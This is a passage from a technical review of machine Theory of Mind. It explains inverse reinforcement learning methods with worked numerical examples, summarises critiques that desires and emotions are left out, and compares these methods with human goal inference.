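The forward model supplies $P(\tau\mid R)$. It starts from the value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, assuming that the actor chooses well from then on:

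$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s').$$

If the observer assumed that the actor always takes the action with the highest $Q$, a single suboptimal action would rule out the actor's true goal. For example, if someone walking to a café briefly turned aside, the observer would assign the café a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

Most researchers therefore assume Boltzmann rationality:

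$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the actor picks the best action. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best one. For a given $\beta$, the choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions. If one action's value is 1 higher than another's, then with $\beta=1$ the actor is $e\approx2.7$ times as likely to take it.

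Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, describe $\beta$ as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the actor. They also justify the formula for an observer who knows only how good the actor's choices are on average. Of the many policies that fit this description, the Boltzmann policy has the most entropy, or uncertainty, so it adds no further assumptions. This argument is not evidence that people choose this way.

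### The café and the library

Suppose an actor in a corridor wants to reach either a café to the left or a library to the right. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, and there is no discounting. The observer initially considers both goals equally likely and sets $\beta=1$.

If the actor wants the café, a step to the left brings it one step nearer, and a step to the right takes it one step further away. The step right therefore leads to a walk that is two steps longer in total, so its value is lower by 2. The probability of a step left is

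$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{café})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx0.881.$$

If the actor wants the library, the same reasoning gives a step left a probability of 0.119. After one step left, the café has a probability of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.881}{0.5\times0.881+0.5\times0.119}\approx0.88.$$

For a second step left, we multiply by the same two numbers again. The odds on the café were $e^2\approx7.4$ to 1 after the first step and are now $e^4\approx55$ to 1, a probability of 98%.

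| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 50% | 50% |
| One step left | 88% | 73% |
| Two steps left | 98% | 88% |

With $\beta=0.5$, the observer expects more mistakes and so learns less from each step. It needs to see two steps to become as confident as the other observer was after one.

This kind of inference is often called inverse planning. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré explain, early Bayesian models of this type are a special case of IRL in which the reward function has a fixed form, with the same penalty for every step until the actor reaches its goal. The observer only has to infer the goal. Desires are usually more complicated. A person may like the café a little more than the library, dislike crossing the road, and be willing to walk further on a sunny day.

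The usual way to represent such trade-offs is to describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as "in the café" or "crossing a road", and to give each feature a weight:

$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+w_2\phi_2(s)+\dots$$

The observer then has to infer the weights from behaviour. Many sets of weights may fit it, including all zeros, which makes any behaviour optimal. The main families of IRL algorithm differ in how they choose among these sets.

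### Maximum margin: the reward that best sets the behaviour apart

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the set of all reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. They then chose the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This rule does not select a reward function whose weights are all zero, because it makes every policy equally good.

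Abbeel and Ng developed the idea into an algorithm that works from recorded trajectories. It summarises a policy by its feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The value of the policy is then simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The algorithm estimates the actor's feature expectations $\mu_E$ from the trajectories, starts with an arbitrary policy of its own, and repeats these steps:

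1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the actor beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
2. If $t$ is below a small tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.

Suppose there are two features, time in the café and time in the library, each measured as a share of total discounted time. The actor spends 80% of its time in the café and 10% in the library. The algorithm's first policy is to move at random.

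| Policy | Café | Library |
|---|---|---|
| The actor | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Random wandering | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Straight to the café | 0.90 | 0 |

The weights that best separate the actor from the random wanderer are 0.93 for the café and −0.37 for the library, with a margin of 0.54. The best policy for these weights is to go straight to the café and stay there, which gives the last row of the table. The algorithm then looks for weights under which the actor beats both policies. The best are 0.45 for the café and 0.89 for the library, with a margin of only 0.04. The algorithm stops because this margin is below the tolerance of 0.05.

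The algorithm has found a policy that imitates the actor well. The policy goes straight to the café on 80% of occasions and wanders on the other 20%, so it spends 78% of its time in the café and 6% in the library, close to the actor's own figures. If two policies have feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of each other, their values differ by at most $\epsilon$ for any true weights of length at most 1. But the final weights rate the library twice as high as the café, which is odd for an actor that spends most of its time in the café.

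Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the actor's reward function, but they guarantee that the imitation will do nearly as well as the actor, judged by the actor's own reward function. That is good enough for teaching a machine to drive, but an observer who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the reward function itself. Ruiz-Serra and Harré suggest that even a copied policy may count as a form of Theory of Mind. They compare it to simulation theory in psychology, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds to imitate them. They compare inferring rewards to the rival view that people reason about others with something like a scientific theory.

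Maximum-margin methods have more trouble when the actor makes mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there may then be no single reward function that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The same problem can arise when the observer has left out something that matters to the actor.

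### Maximum entropy: a probability for every path

Ziebart and colleagues instead give every possible path a probability. They require that the paths, weighted by these probabilities, contain the same average amount of each feature as the observed ones. Many distributions do so, and they choose the one with the most entropy, which has no preferences among paths beyond those that the features imply. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

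$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot f_\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(w\cdot f_{\tau'})},$$

where $f_\tau$ is the total of each feature along path $\tau$. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. This is the Boltzmann assumption again, applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

To find the weights, the algorithm compares the observed feature totals with the totals predicted by the current weights. If drivers cover more miles of motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles, and it lowers the weight on any feature whose observed total is below the prediction. Adding up every path separately would take too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the end states to compute the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each state. If each action has only one possible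 outcome, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one.

Applying the Boltzmann formula to paths gives different results from applying it to actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. Route 3 leaves the others at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a road and divide later. A model that compares the best outcome of each action rates the two options at the first junction equally, so it assigns a probability of 50% to route 3 and 25% to each of the others. The maximum-entropy model, which applies the formula to paths, assigns a third to each route.

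This difference can affect what an observer infers. Suppose drivers use each route a third of the time. With $\beta=1$, an observer using the action-based model would expect half of them to take route 3, and would wrongly attribute the shortfall to a dislike of route 3 worth $\ln 2\approx0.69$ units of reward.

Later work on maximum causal entropy, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré also review, extends the approach to worlds where actions have uncertain outcomes. It uses an ordinary Boltzmann policy over actions but replaces the best value in each state with a "soft" one:

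$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a).$$

The soft value is higher when there are several good ways to continue. In the three-route example, it makes the road that leads to two routes worth $\ln 2$ more than the road that leads to one. The actor then takes the shared road two-thirds of the time, so it again takes each route a third of the time.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

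| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice of actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model also assigned nearly three times as much probability to the routes drivers took as the action-based model did, on a geometric average. Its lead on the other measures was smaller but statistically significant. Much of a taxi driver's route can be predicted from the destination by assuming the driver wants to get there quickly. Inferring finer preferences added about six percentage points to the share of the route predicted.

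The same model can infer a destination that the observer doesn't know. When a driver has gone from A to B, the probability of each destination $g$ is

$$P(g\mid A\to B)\propto P(g)\,\frac{\sum_{\tau:B\to g}\exp(w\cdot f_\tau)}{\sum_{\tau:A\to g}\exp(w\cdot f_\tau)}.$$

The numerator measures how good the routes from B to the destination are, and the denominator measures how good the routes from A were. A destination becomes more likely if the driver has made progress towards it. In one of the paper's examples, a driver heads west, which is a very inefficient way to reach any of three destinations in the east. The model gives these three almost no probability and divides the rest between the other two, mainly according to how common they were in past trips.

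### Bayesian IRL: keeping every candidate in play

The maximum-entropy method gives probabilities for paths, but it still settles on one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a probability distribution over reward functions. In the form that Ruiz-Serra and Harré give, each observed action counts as separate evidence:

$$P(R\mid\tau)\propto P(R)\prod_t\pi_R(a_t\mid s_t),$$

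where $\pi_R$ is the Boltzmann policy for reward function $R$. This is the café calculation with every possible reward function in place of two goals.

There are usually far too many reward functions to list, so the algorithm samples them with a random walk, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, it makes a small change to the current reward function and computes how the actor would behave under the new one. If the new reward function is more probable than the current one given the evidence, the algorithm moves to it. If it is half as probable, the algorithm moves to it half the time and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the algorithm spends time on each reward function in proportion to its probability, so a record of where it has been approximates the whole distribution.

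The observer can use the prior to encode what it knows about actors in general. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the observer knows nothing. For tasks in which an actor has to reach something, they suggest a prior that gives most states low or negative rewards and a few states high ones. Ruiz-Serra and Harré think using prior knowledge is important for Theory of Mind, because actions alone give too little information about desires. For example, an observer could use one prior for commuters and another for tourists.

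Ruiz-Serra and Harré add that a measure of the observer's uncertainty is useful. A robot that assigns two goals similar probabilities can act cautiously until it learns more, or do something that will prompt the person to reveal their goal. An algorithm that returns only the best guess doesn't show whether another was almost as good.

Most other IRL methods can also be interpreted in Bayesian terms. Ramachandran and Amir argued that Ng and Russell's original method amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards close to zero. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe later work that extends this argument to most IRL algorithms. Each of them scores a reward function by how well it fits the behaviour and by how plausible it was beforehand, and this second score is a prior even if the designers didn't think of it as one.

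### Adding beliefs

All the algorithms described so far assume that the actor knows what state it is in and what its actions do, so they attribute every surprising choice to an unusual desire or a mistake. Ruiz-Serra and Harré show where the other mental states fit into the formalism.

| Mental state | Part of the formalism | In the café example |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | The reward function $R$ | Wanting to be at the café |
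| Belief about what actions do | The transition model that the actor has in mind, which may differ from the real $T$ | Expecting this corridor to lead to the café |
| Belief about how things are | The belief state $b$, based on what the actor has observed | Thinking that the café is open |
| Intention | The policy $\pi$ | Walking left |

Most IRL research has concentrated on the first row. To allow for false beliefs, the observer models the actor's situation as a POMDP. The actor then chooses according to its belief state, so the observer has to consider desires and beliefs together:

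$$P(R,b_0\mid\tau)\propto P(\tau\mid R,b_0)\,P(R)\,P(b_0).$$

Here $b_0$ is what the actor believed at the start, and the formula assumes that desires and initial beliefs are independent. For each combination of the two, the observer works out what the actor could see from each place it passed, how its beliefs would have changed, and how likely it would then be to take the steps it took.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that infers an actor's desires, beliefs and perceptions from its movements. The model assumes that everyone knows the actor's position, but that the actor may be uncertain about the rest of the world. It also uses later behaviour to revise earlier conclusions. If an actor walks away from a café, passes a sign saying that it is open, and turns round, the turn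 is evidence that the actor believed the café was closed when it set off. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) builds on this work to study how people use and interpret everyday statements about what somebody believes.

The corridor example shows how much a belief can matter. Suppose the observer knows that the actor usually goes to the café, and so assigns a prior probability of 80% to the desire for the café and 20% to the desire for the library. The actor now takes two steps to the right, and $\beta$ is still 1.

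If the actor knows that the café is open, two steps right are very unlikely for someone who wants it: $0.119^2\approx0.014$. For someone who wants the library, the probability is $0.881^2\approx0.776$. The probability that the actor wants the café falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.014}{0.8\times0.014+0.2\times0.776}\approx0.07.$$

Now suppose there was an even chance that the actor believed the café was closed, in which case it would go to the library whatever it wanted. This gives four combinations of belief and desire.

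| Desire and belief | Prior | Probability of two steps right | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the café, believes it open | 0.40 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1% |
| Wants the café, believes it closed | 0.40 | 0.776 | 0.310 | 66% |
| Wants the library, believes the café open | 0.10 | 0.776 | 0.078 | 16% |
| Wants the library, believes the café closed | 0.10 | 0.776 | 0.078 | 16% |

Each row's posterior is its product divided by the sum of all four products, which is 0.471. Adding the posteriors of the first two rows gives a 67% probability that the actor wants the café. The observer's probability that the actor thinks the café is closed has also risen, from 50% to 82%.

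After the same two steps, the probability that the actor wants to go to the café is 7% under one assumption about its beliefs and 67% under another. If the observer were certain that the actor believed the café was closed, the steps would provide no evidence about its desire, and the probability would stay at 80%. An observer that ignores beliefs would conclude that a regular customer had lost interest in coffee, which would probably be wrong in this last case.

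The 67% depends on the observer assuming, before watching, a 50% chance that the actor held the mistaken belief. If the observer had assumed a 10% chance, the answer would have been 32%. A careful observer would therefore look for other evidence of what the actor believes, such as whether the actor has just read a notice on the café's website.

### The price of the approach

IRL can draw these conclusions from two steps because its designer has already specified the states, what each action does, which features or goals might matter, what the actor might believe, the priors and the value of $\beta$. If the true explanation is not among the explanations the designer included, the observer will pick the best of those that are. Ruiz-Serra and Harré give the example of a blind person who finds the way down a street by touch and sound. An observer could describe this person's route by visual features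 and infer a reward function from them, though the walker doesn't use those features.

Jara-Ettinger defends the approach but thinks its usual reward functions are too simple. They assign a number to each state without explaining where the reward comes from, so they are little help in predicting what the actor will want somewhere new. They also don't represent how desires depend on one another. Someone may want coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither on its own. Some researchers have replaced the list of numbers with logical formulas or small programs that can express such conditions. Ho and Griffiths point out that this makes inference more complex and computationally intensive.

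The theory of choice may also be wrong. Ho and Griffiths say that people are not rational in the sense the classical theory requires, as decades of experiments have shown. Jara-Ettinger also worries that IRL assumes everyone makes decisions in the same way, whereas people know that a friend may be forgetful or impatient, or may miss a solution that looks obvious afterwards. Setting a different $\beta$ for each friend can't capture these differences, because $\beta$ only changes how many mistakes the model allows for.

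A designer can respond by improving the forward model. Prospect theory, for example, keeps the basic form of expected utility but allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. Resource rationality, which Ho and Griffiths favour, assumes that people make good use of limited time and attention. It treats each piece of thinking as an action that uses some of that time and attention, so the same mathematics can describe both walking to a café and deciding how long to think about going.

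Research on choices between gambles gives some idea of how much hand-built theories help predict behavior. In a 2015 competition that provided 90 pairs of gambles for training, models by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological theories. In a later study with over 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network predicted choices better than every existing theory, but a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with far less data. Ho and Griffiths conclude that psychological theory is still worth building in where possible. These studies tested predictions of choices rather than inferences about desires, but an observer who infers desires from choices depends on the same forward model.

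IRL also takes a lot of computation. Most algorithms have to solve a complete planning problem to test a single candidate reward function, and they may test thousands. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves one in every round, and Ramachandran and Amir's has to update its plan at every step of the random walk. Ziebart and colleagues considered only reasonably good routes through Pittsburgh, partly to save computing time.

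Beliefs make this much worse, because a model has to combine each possible desire with each set of beliefs the actor might hold. In Doering and colleagues' simulated town, a pedestrian may believe that each of the 24 places is open or closed, which allows $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, sets of beliefs. Jara-Ettinger objects that current models have to evaluate complete descriptions of this kind, whereas people consider only the few beliefs that matter. When Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, an onlooker infers that she didn't know about the wine, and doesn't wonder whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that a machine could likewise start by assuming that the actor shares its beliefs, and consider only important differences.

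Researchers have reduced the computation in several ways. Some use a simplified decision problem that can be solved quickly, and others train a neural network to represent the reward function or estimate the value of actions directly. Jara-Ettinger suggests using a network to get a fast first estimate of the actor's mental states and then refining it with a full forward model.

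## The criticism that desires and emotions are left out

ToMnet has no variable for an actor's desires or emotions, and IRL has one only for desires. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020) argue that machines must be able to reason about both before they can safely share roads and hospitals with people. Langley and colleagues argue similarly in their review, and Cuzzolin and Morelli (2026) propose a design to fill the gap in *From Psychology and Neuroscience to AI*. Fabio Cuzzolin, a computer scientist at Oxford Brookes University, co-wrote all three papers, so they are better read as one developing position than as three independent judgements.

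### Hot and cold cognition

The critics borrow their main distinction, between cold and hot cognition, from psychology. Cold cognition is thinking in which emotion plays no part, such as working out a chess move. Hot cognition is social thinking, and thinking that emotions influence. Predicting that Harold will walk to the north lot because he saw the truck there is fairly cold, while predicting that he will be disappointed, and perhaps too annoyed to look anywhere else, is hot. Cuzzolin and colleagues say that AI has mostly dealt with cold cognition, for example in playing games and diagnosing diabetes from images of the retina.

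Langley and colleagues cite brain-imaging evidence that people process others' thoughts somewhat differently from their feelings. In a 2015 experiment by Schlaffke and colleagues, participants saw the same material but answered questions about either what someone thought or how someone felt. Both tasks activated a shared core of brain regions, but activity elsewhere differed enough for a classifier to tell the two conditions apart with 85% accuracy. This suggests that a model of beliefs and intentions covers only part of how people understand each other, though a machine need not divide the task in the same way.

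Psychologists also disagree about how people understand one another. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds to work out what others would do. The rival view, theory-theory, is that children form theories about other people and test them against experience. Langley and colleagues loosely associate simulation with hot cognition, because it draws on the observer's own motivations, and theory-theory with cold cognition.

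Cuzzolin and colleagues prefer simulation theory. They object that theory-theory requires people to store a very large number of theories about others, whereas simulation reuses the machinery people already need for their own decisions. This objection is weaker against inverse planning, which applies one theory of choice to everyone and varies only the desires and beliefs.

### The ice-cream van and the elevator

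Cuzzolin and colleagues gave an earlier version of Langley and colleagues' example of the child and the ice cream truck. Some children are walking along the pavement towards school, and their movement so far suggests that they will carry on. Then they spot an ice-cream van across the road, change their minds and run over to it. A system that predicts only from past motion will miss this, because the children's reason for crossing doesn't show in how they moved before.

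Average accuracy can hide a severe failure of this kind, as this invented example shows. Suppose a van is present on one walk in fifty, and children suddenly cross on 30% of walks with a van and 2% of walks without one. A system that uses only motion will predict the overall average, 2.6%, every time. When a van is present, its estimate is nearly twelve times too low. Yet its average loss, on the measure used for ToMnet, is 0.119, not much worse than the 0.108 of a system that also uses the van's presence.

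Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls such rare situations the "long tail" and argues that only Theory of Mind has the potential to cope with them. But Cuzzolin leaves open how an observer that builds its Theory of Mind from what it has observed can use it in situations it has hardly ever observed.

The critics' other example involves no motion. An elderly person is standing in a hallway with stairs and an elevator, and people expect them to take the elevator based only on their age and surroundings.

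Both examples count against predicting from motion alone, but a direct mapping can also use other information. ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every object in it. With enough vans and children in its training data, a similar network could learn that children near vans tend to cross. In the hallway example, it could learn that old people tend to take elevators, without representing desires or emotions. Such associations are more likely to fail with an attraction that was absent from training, such as a street magician, whereas an observer that knew what children enjoy could still expect them to cross.

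Cuzzolin and colleagues cite reviews of research on predicting human movement, which concluded that models mapping observations directly to actions are insufficient. They also cite evidence that cue-based inference predicts less accurately than models of mental states. Langley and colleagues' later review includes a result less favourable to their case, from a study by Choudhury and colleagues (2019) that compared ways for an autonomous car to deal with a human driver. One method assumed that the driver approximately maximised an unknown reward function, while another trained a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. The reward-based method did better with little data, but the direct network did better with plenty of data, and far better when the assumptions about the driver were badly wrong. The driving examples therefore do not show that direct mapping must fail in driving.

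The critics also want a machine to explain behaviour. Cuzzolin describes this as the inverse of explainable AI, because it means explaining humans to machines. A network might correctly estimate a 30% chance that the children will cross without representing their desire for ice cream. Explaining their behaviour by that desire would also show what should change the car's prediction. For instance, if the van drives away, the children no longer have that reason to cross.

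### Three separate complaints

The critics' case contains three complaints, which apply to different systems.

The criticism that a system doesn't explicitly represent desires applies to ToMnet but not to IRL. Researchers must work out how to interpret ToMnet's embeddings before they can identify the desires it infers for an actor.

IRL can be criticized for leaving out emotions, and so can the Bayesian models that add beliefs. Langley and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Ong and colleagues, who found that researchers had done less work on inferring emotions than on inferring other mental states. But some models compute emotions from desires and events, so the mathematics does not rule emotions out.

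Standard IRL also assumes that preferences stay fixed, which fits poorly with actors who are still finding out what they like. Langley and colleagues describe a study by Chan and colleagues in which a robot helped a person who was repeatedly choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The robot could see the person's choices but not the winnings. Robots that modelled the person as learning tended to do better, even when their model of the learning was wrong.

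The complaint that a system does not learn from experience is aimed mainly at belief-desire-intention (BDI) models, in which designers program an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Cuzzolin and colleagues object that such models often take other agents' mental states as given and cannot revise their rules. ToMnet does much better because it learns about actors entirely from examples. But its weights stay fixed after training, and when Nguyen and colleagues trained it on one type of actor after another, it did much worse. Langley and colleagues want continual learning, in which a system keeps learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

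These complaints are hard to answer all at once. Programming desires by hand makes them explicit but leaves the system nothing to learn, while ToMnet's embeddings have no labels because the network is free to learn its own. Cuzzolin and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour cannot reveal preferences without assumptions about rationality, which is a problem for any system that has to learn desires purely from behaviour.

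### Trust and respect as shortcuts

In *Abstracting Minds*, Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2022) also want machines to use richer social concepts, but they do not criticize goal-predicting networks for leaving out desires or emotions. They worry that an agent working with people over a long time will acquire too many separate beliefs about them to store, maintain and use. They propose combining these beliefs into abstractions such as respect or trust. For example, a software doctor might know that a human colleague went to a top medical school and won an award, and believe that she has a perfect diagnostic record. It concludes that she is excellent, and therefore that it respects her. In a disagreement, it can then consult this conclusion instead of all the evidence.

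Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *TOMA*, write such rules in epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about what agents know and believe. If $A$ is the software doctor, $D$ the human doctor and $B_A$ means "$A$ believes that", one rule is

$$B_A\big(\text{Doctor}(D)\wedge\text{MedicalCollaboration}(A,D)\rightarrow\text{Trust}(A,D)\big).$$

That is, $A$ believes that if $D$ is a doctor and the two are collaborating on a medical case, then $A$ trusts $D$. Since $A$ knows that both conditions hold, it infers that it trusts $D$ and can accept $D$'s diagnosis without calling in another doctor. If $A$ later sees $D$ make critical mistakes, another rule cancels the trust.

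The same logic applies to beliefs about beliefs. Suppose a patient lies to $D$, and $A$ infers that he does not trust her. If $A$ also believes that $D$ thinks the patient trusts her, it warns her to treat the interview with caution.

The TOMA paper also criticises existing Theory of Mind models, but mainly because they are tailored to restricted settings such as simple games. It adds that POMDPs can require a lot of computation, and that machine learning usually needs many interactions to learn whom to trust. A person, by contrast, can trust an unfamiliar doctor at once because of her job.

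The logic has the advantage that anyone can see why $A$ trusted $D$. But people wrote the rules, and the medical cases are illustrations, not experiments, so we don't yet know whether an agent using the rules would make better decisions. Erdogan and colleagues warn that abstractions can oversimplify. They say that abstractions could also represent emotions, though the worked examples in TOMA are all about trust.

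### What the critics would build

Trusting people because of their job is a kind of stereotyping, and stereotypes are central to Cuzzolin and Morelli's design, which is a hierarchy of predictions. The lowest levels deal with what the observer sees and hears, the next with actions, and higher ones with desires and intentions. Personality traits are at the top because they last longest.

Each level predicts the state of the level below, and prediction errors travel back up. If the observer thinks someone wants a drink, it raises the probability that the person will fetch water or juice and lowers the probability that they will make a sandwich. If the person then takes out bread, the error leads the observer to revise its estimate of the desire. It would revise its estimate of a personality trait only after many such errors.

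Cuzzolin and Morelli do not sharply distinguish desires from intentions. Wanting to eat leads to wanting to make a sandwich, which leads to wanting to fetch the bread, and each is more specific and shorter-lived than the one before.

The observer's initial expectations come from two sources. One is stereotypes, which link recognisable groups of people to personality traits, and those traits to likely mental states. For example, an observer that takes someone to be honest will expect them to hand in a lost wallet. The other source is self-simulation, in which the observer works out what it would do in the same situation. It gives the simulation more weight when it knows little about the person or when the person resembles it.

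Both sources have problems. Cuzzolin and Morelli justify simulation by the similarity between human minds, but a car is a poor model of a child because it has no appetite for ice cream. On stereotypes, they cite a 1980 study by Sagar and Schofield in which participants judged black people's behaviour to be more threatening than white people's. They regard the slow revision of stereotypes as an advantage because it keeps useful categories stable, but it would also keep prejudices stable.

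To implement the design, Cuzzolin and Morelli would train small neural networks, or modules, to represent relations between mental states. One module might represent how anger tends to make people want to hit someone. When the system recognises a kind of agent, it connects suitable modules into a simulation of that agent. Reinforcement learning then rewards arrangements that predict the agent's behaviour correctly and penalises those that do not. Reusing modules avoids training a separate network for every kind of person.

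However, if the reward depends only on predicting behaviour, a module labelled "anger" may come to represent something else that predicts behaviour equally well. Cuzzolin and colleagues suggested in 2020 that experts would have to label recordings of behaviour with the actors' emotions, desires and intentions. They expected this to be very time-consuming.

### What exists so far

Cuzzolin and Morelli outline their model but leave building and testing it to future work. They support it with evidence from brain imaging, but Cuzzolin wrote a month later that neuroscience cannot yet strongly inform the design of a machine Theory of Mind.

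Other researchers have built some of the parts separately. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) describes a deep-learning model that learns to estimate others' mental states by observing itself, an approach close to simulation theory. The paper also lists earlier systems, such as Winfield's from 2018, that infer others' mental states without learning how to do so.

*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) describes an observer with separate modules for belief and desire. The belief module updates the actor's belief after each observation, and the desire module turns that belief into an intention. Either module can be a neural network or a hand-written rule. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) adds emotions and biases to a model of beliefs and goals.

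The table compares these approaches with the earlier ones. It has separate rows for ordinary IRL and for the wider version that also infers beliefs.

| Approach | Beliefs | Desires | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | Implicit at most, except when trained on actors' own reports | Implicit, in the embedding | No variable |
| Ordinary IRL | None, as the actor is assumed to know the world | Explicit | No variable |
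| IRL with beliefs | Explicit | Explicit | No variable |
| BDI models | Explicit, often preset | Explicit, often preset | Not among the three basic states |
| *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* | Explicit | Explicit | No module |
| *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* | Explicit | Explicit, as goals | Explicit |
| TOMA | Explicit | No operator for them | Possible as abstractions |
| Cuzzolin and Morelli (not built) | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

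### The ToMnet-N analysis

Critics of ToMnet have also built their own version to test whether such a network infers mental states or recognises patterns from its training. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin describe their open-source model, ToMnet-N, in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume from Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

They made three changes to discourage the network from relying on misleading patterns. ToMnet-N predicts one action at a time instead of several kinds of outcome at once. It has no mental state net, because they thought including one might encourage the network to take shortcuts. They also generated more varied maps with an algorithm called Wave Function Collapse. After making these changes, they repeated the main ToMnet experiments, including a false-belief test based on the Sally-Anne task.

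ToMnet-N predicted trajectories accurately. But about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenes, and Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin conclude that its success came mostly from recognising patterns in this data. They suggest that progress may require a different kind of architecture.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the paper gives little evidence for it. It reports no accuracy figures and no comparison with a version trained without false-belief scenes, which would show how much those scenes contributed. The original ToMnet broadly passed a false-belief test without seeing a swap in training, though perhaps by relying on distance. ToMnet-N is also a less direct test of the original because it leaves out the mental state net, without which the original predicted the next action less well.

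### When a missing mental state matters

One reply to the critics is that a network can represent a desire without a variable named after it, as ToMnet's embeddings did when they grouped actors by favourite object. Ho and Griffiths call ToMnet an important demonstration that fairly standard methods can learn representations like those of a Theory of Mind. But they also cite Nematzadeh and colleagues, who found that standard neural networks have trouble explicitly representing false beliefs. Ho and Griffiths conclude that a system probably needs some built-in assumptions about rational action.

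A plot of embeddings shows that information about desires is present, but not that the network uses it. Studies of language models have tested both for beliefs. Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025* describes studies that used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to identify what characters in a story believe. When researchers used the probes to alter that activity, the models' answers to questions about false beliefs changed significantly. This is good evidence that a network trained without a belief variable can learn to represent beliefs internally and use those representations. The same could be true of desires and emotions, though these studies did not test that.

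Another reply is that a missing mental state matters only if including it would change a prediction, an explanation or a choice of action. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* assumes that emotions affect actions only by influencing goals and beliefs. If $a$ is the next action, $g$ the goal, $b$ the beliefs and $e$ the emotion, this means that

$$P(a\mid g,b,e)=P(a\mid g,b).$$

An observer that already knows Harold's current goal and beliefs therefore gains nothing from his emotion when predicting his next step. But observers rarely know the goal for certain, and emotions can change it. When Harold finds the north lot empty, he may look for the truck or give up on lunch. If an observer can tell that he is fed up, then even before he takes a step, it has reason to expect him to give up.

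The emotion may also matter for explaining Harold's behavior. If he goes back to his desk, an observer with no variable for emotion might conclude that he was never very hungry and wrongly expect him to skip lunch tomorrow.

An inferred mental state can be useful even when it doesn't improve the prediction of what someone will do. Cuzzolin and colleagues give the example of John looking inside the refrigerator. Anyone can predict from experience that he will probably take something out. An observer who infers that he is hungry can also offer him the food in the kitchen cupboard.

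## How the methods compare with human inference

Many supporters of inverse planning offer it as a theory of how people infer goals, as well as a method for machines. The theory predicts that people's judgements about an actor will match those of an observer who works out which desires and beliefs would make the actor's behaviour sensible. A rival theory, cue-based inference, holds that people infer mental states from surface features of behaviour, such as direction or speed, without a model of how mental states cause actions. Networks like ToMnet are another candidate, since they might learn either approach in training.

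### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues' 2017 study is the best-known test on adults. In its first experiment, participants watched overhead animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces, and a building hides one from the student's starting point. Participants rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and judged what he had believed was in the hidden space before he could see it.

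In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, goes far enough to see the Lebanese truck in the other space, and turns back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, although the Mexican truck is not in the scene.

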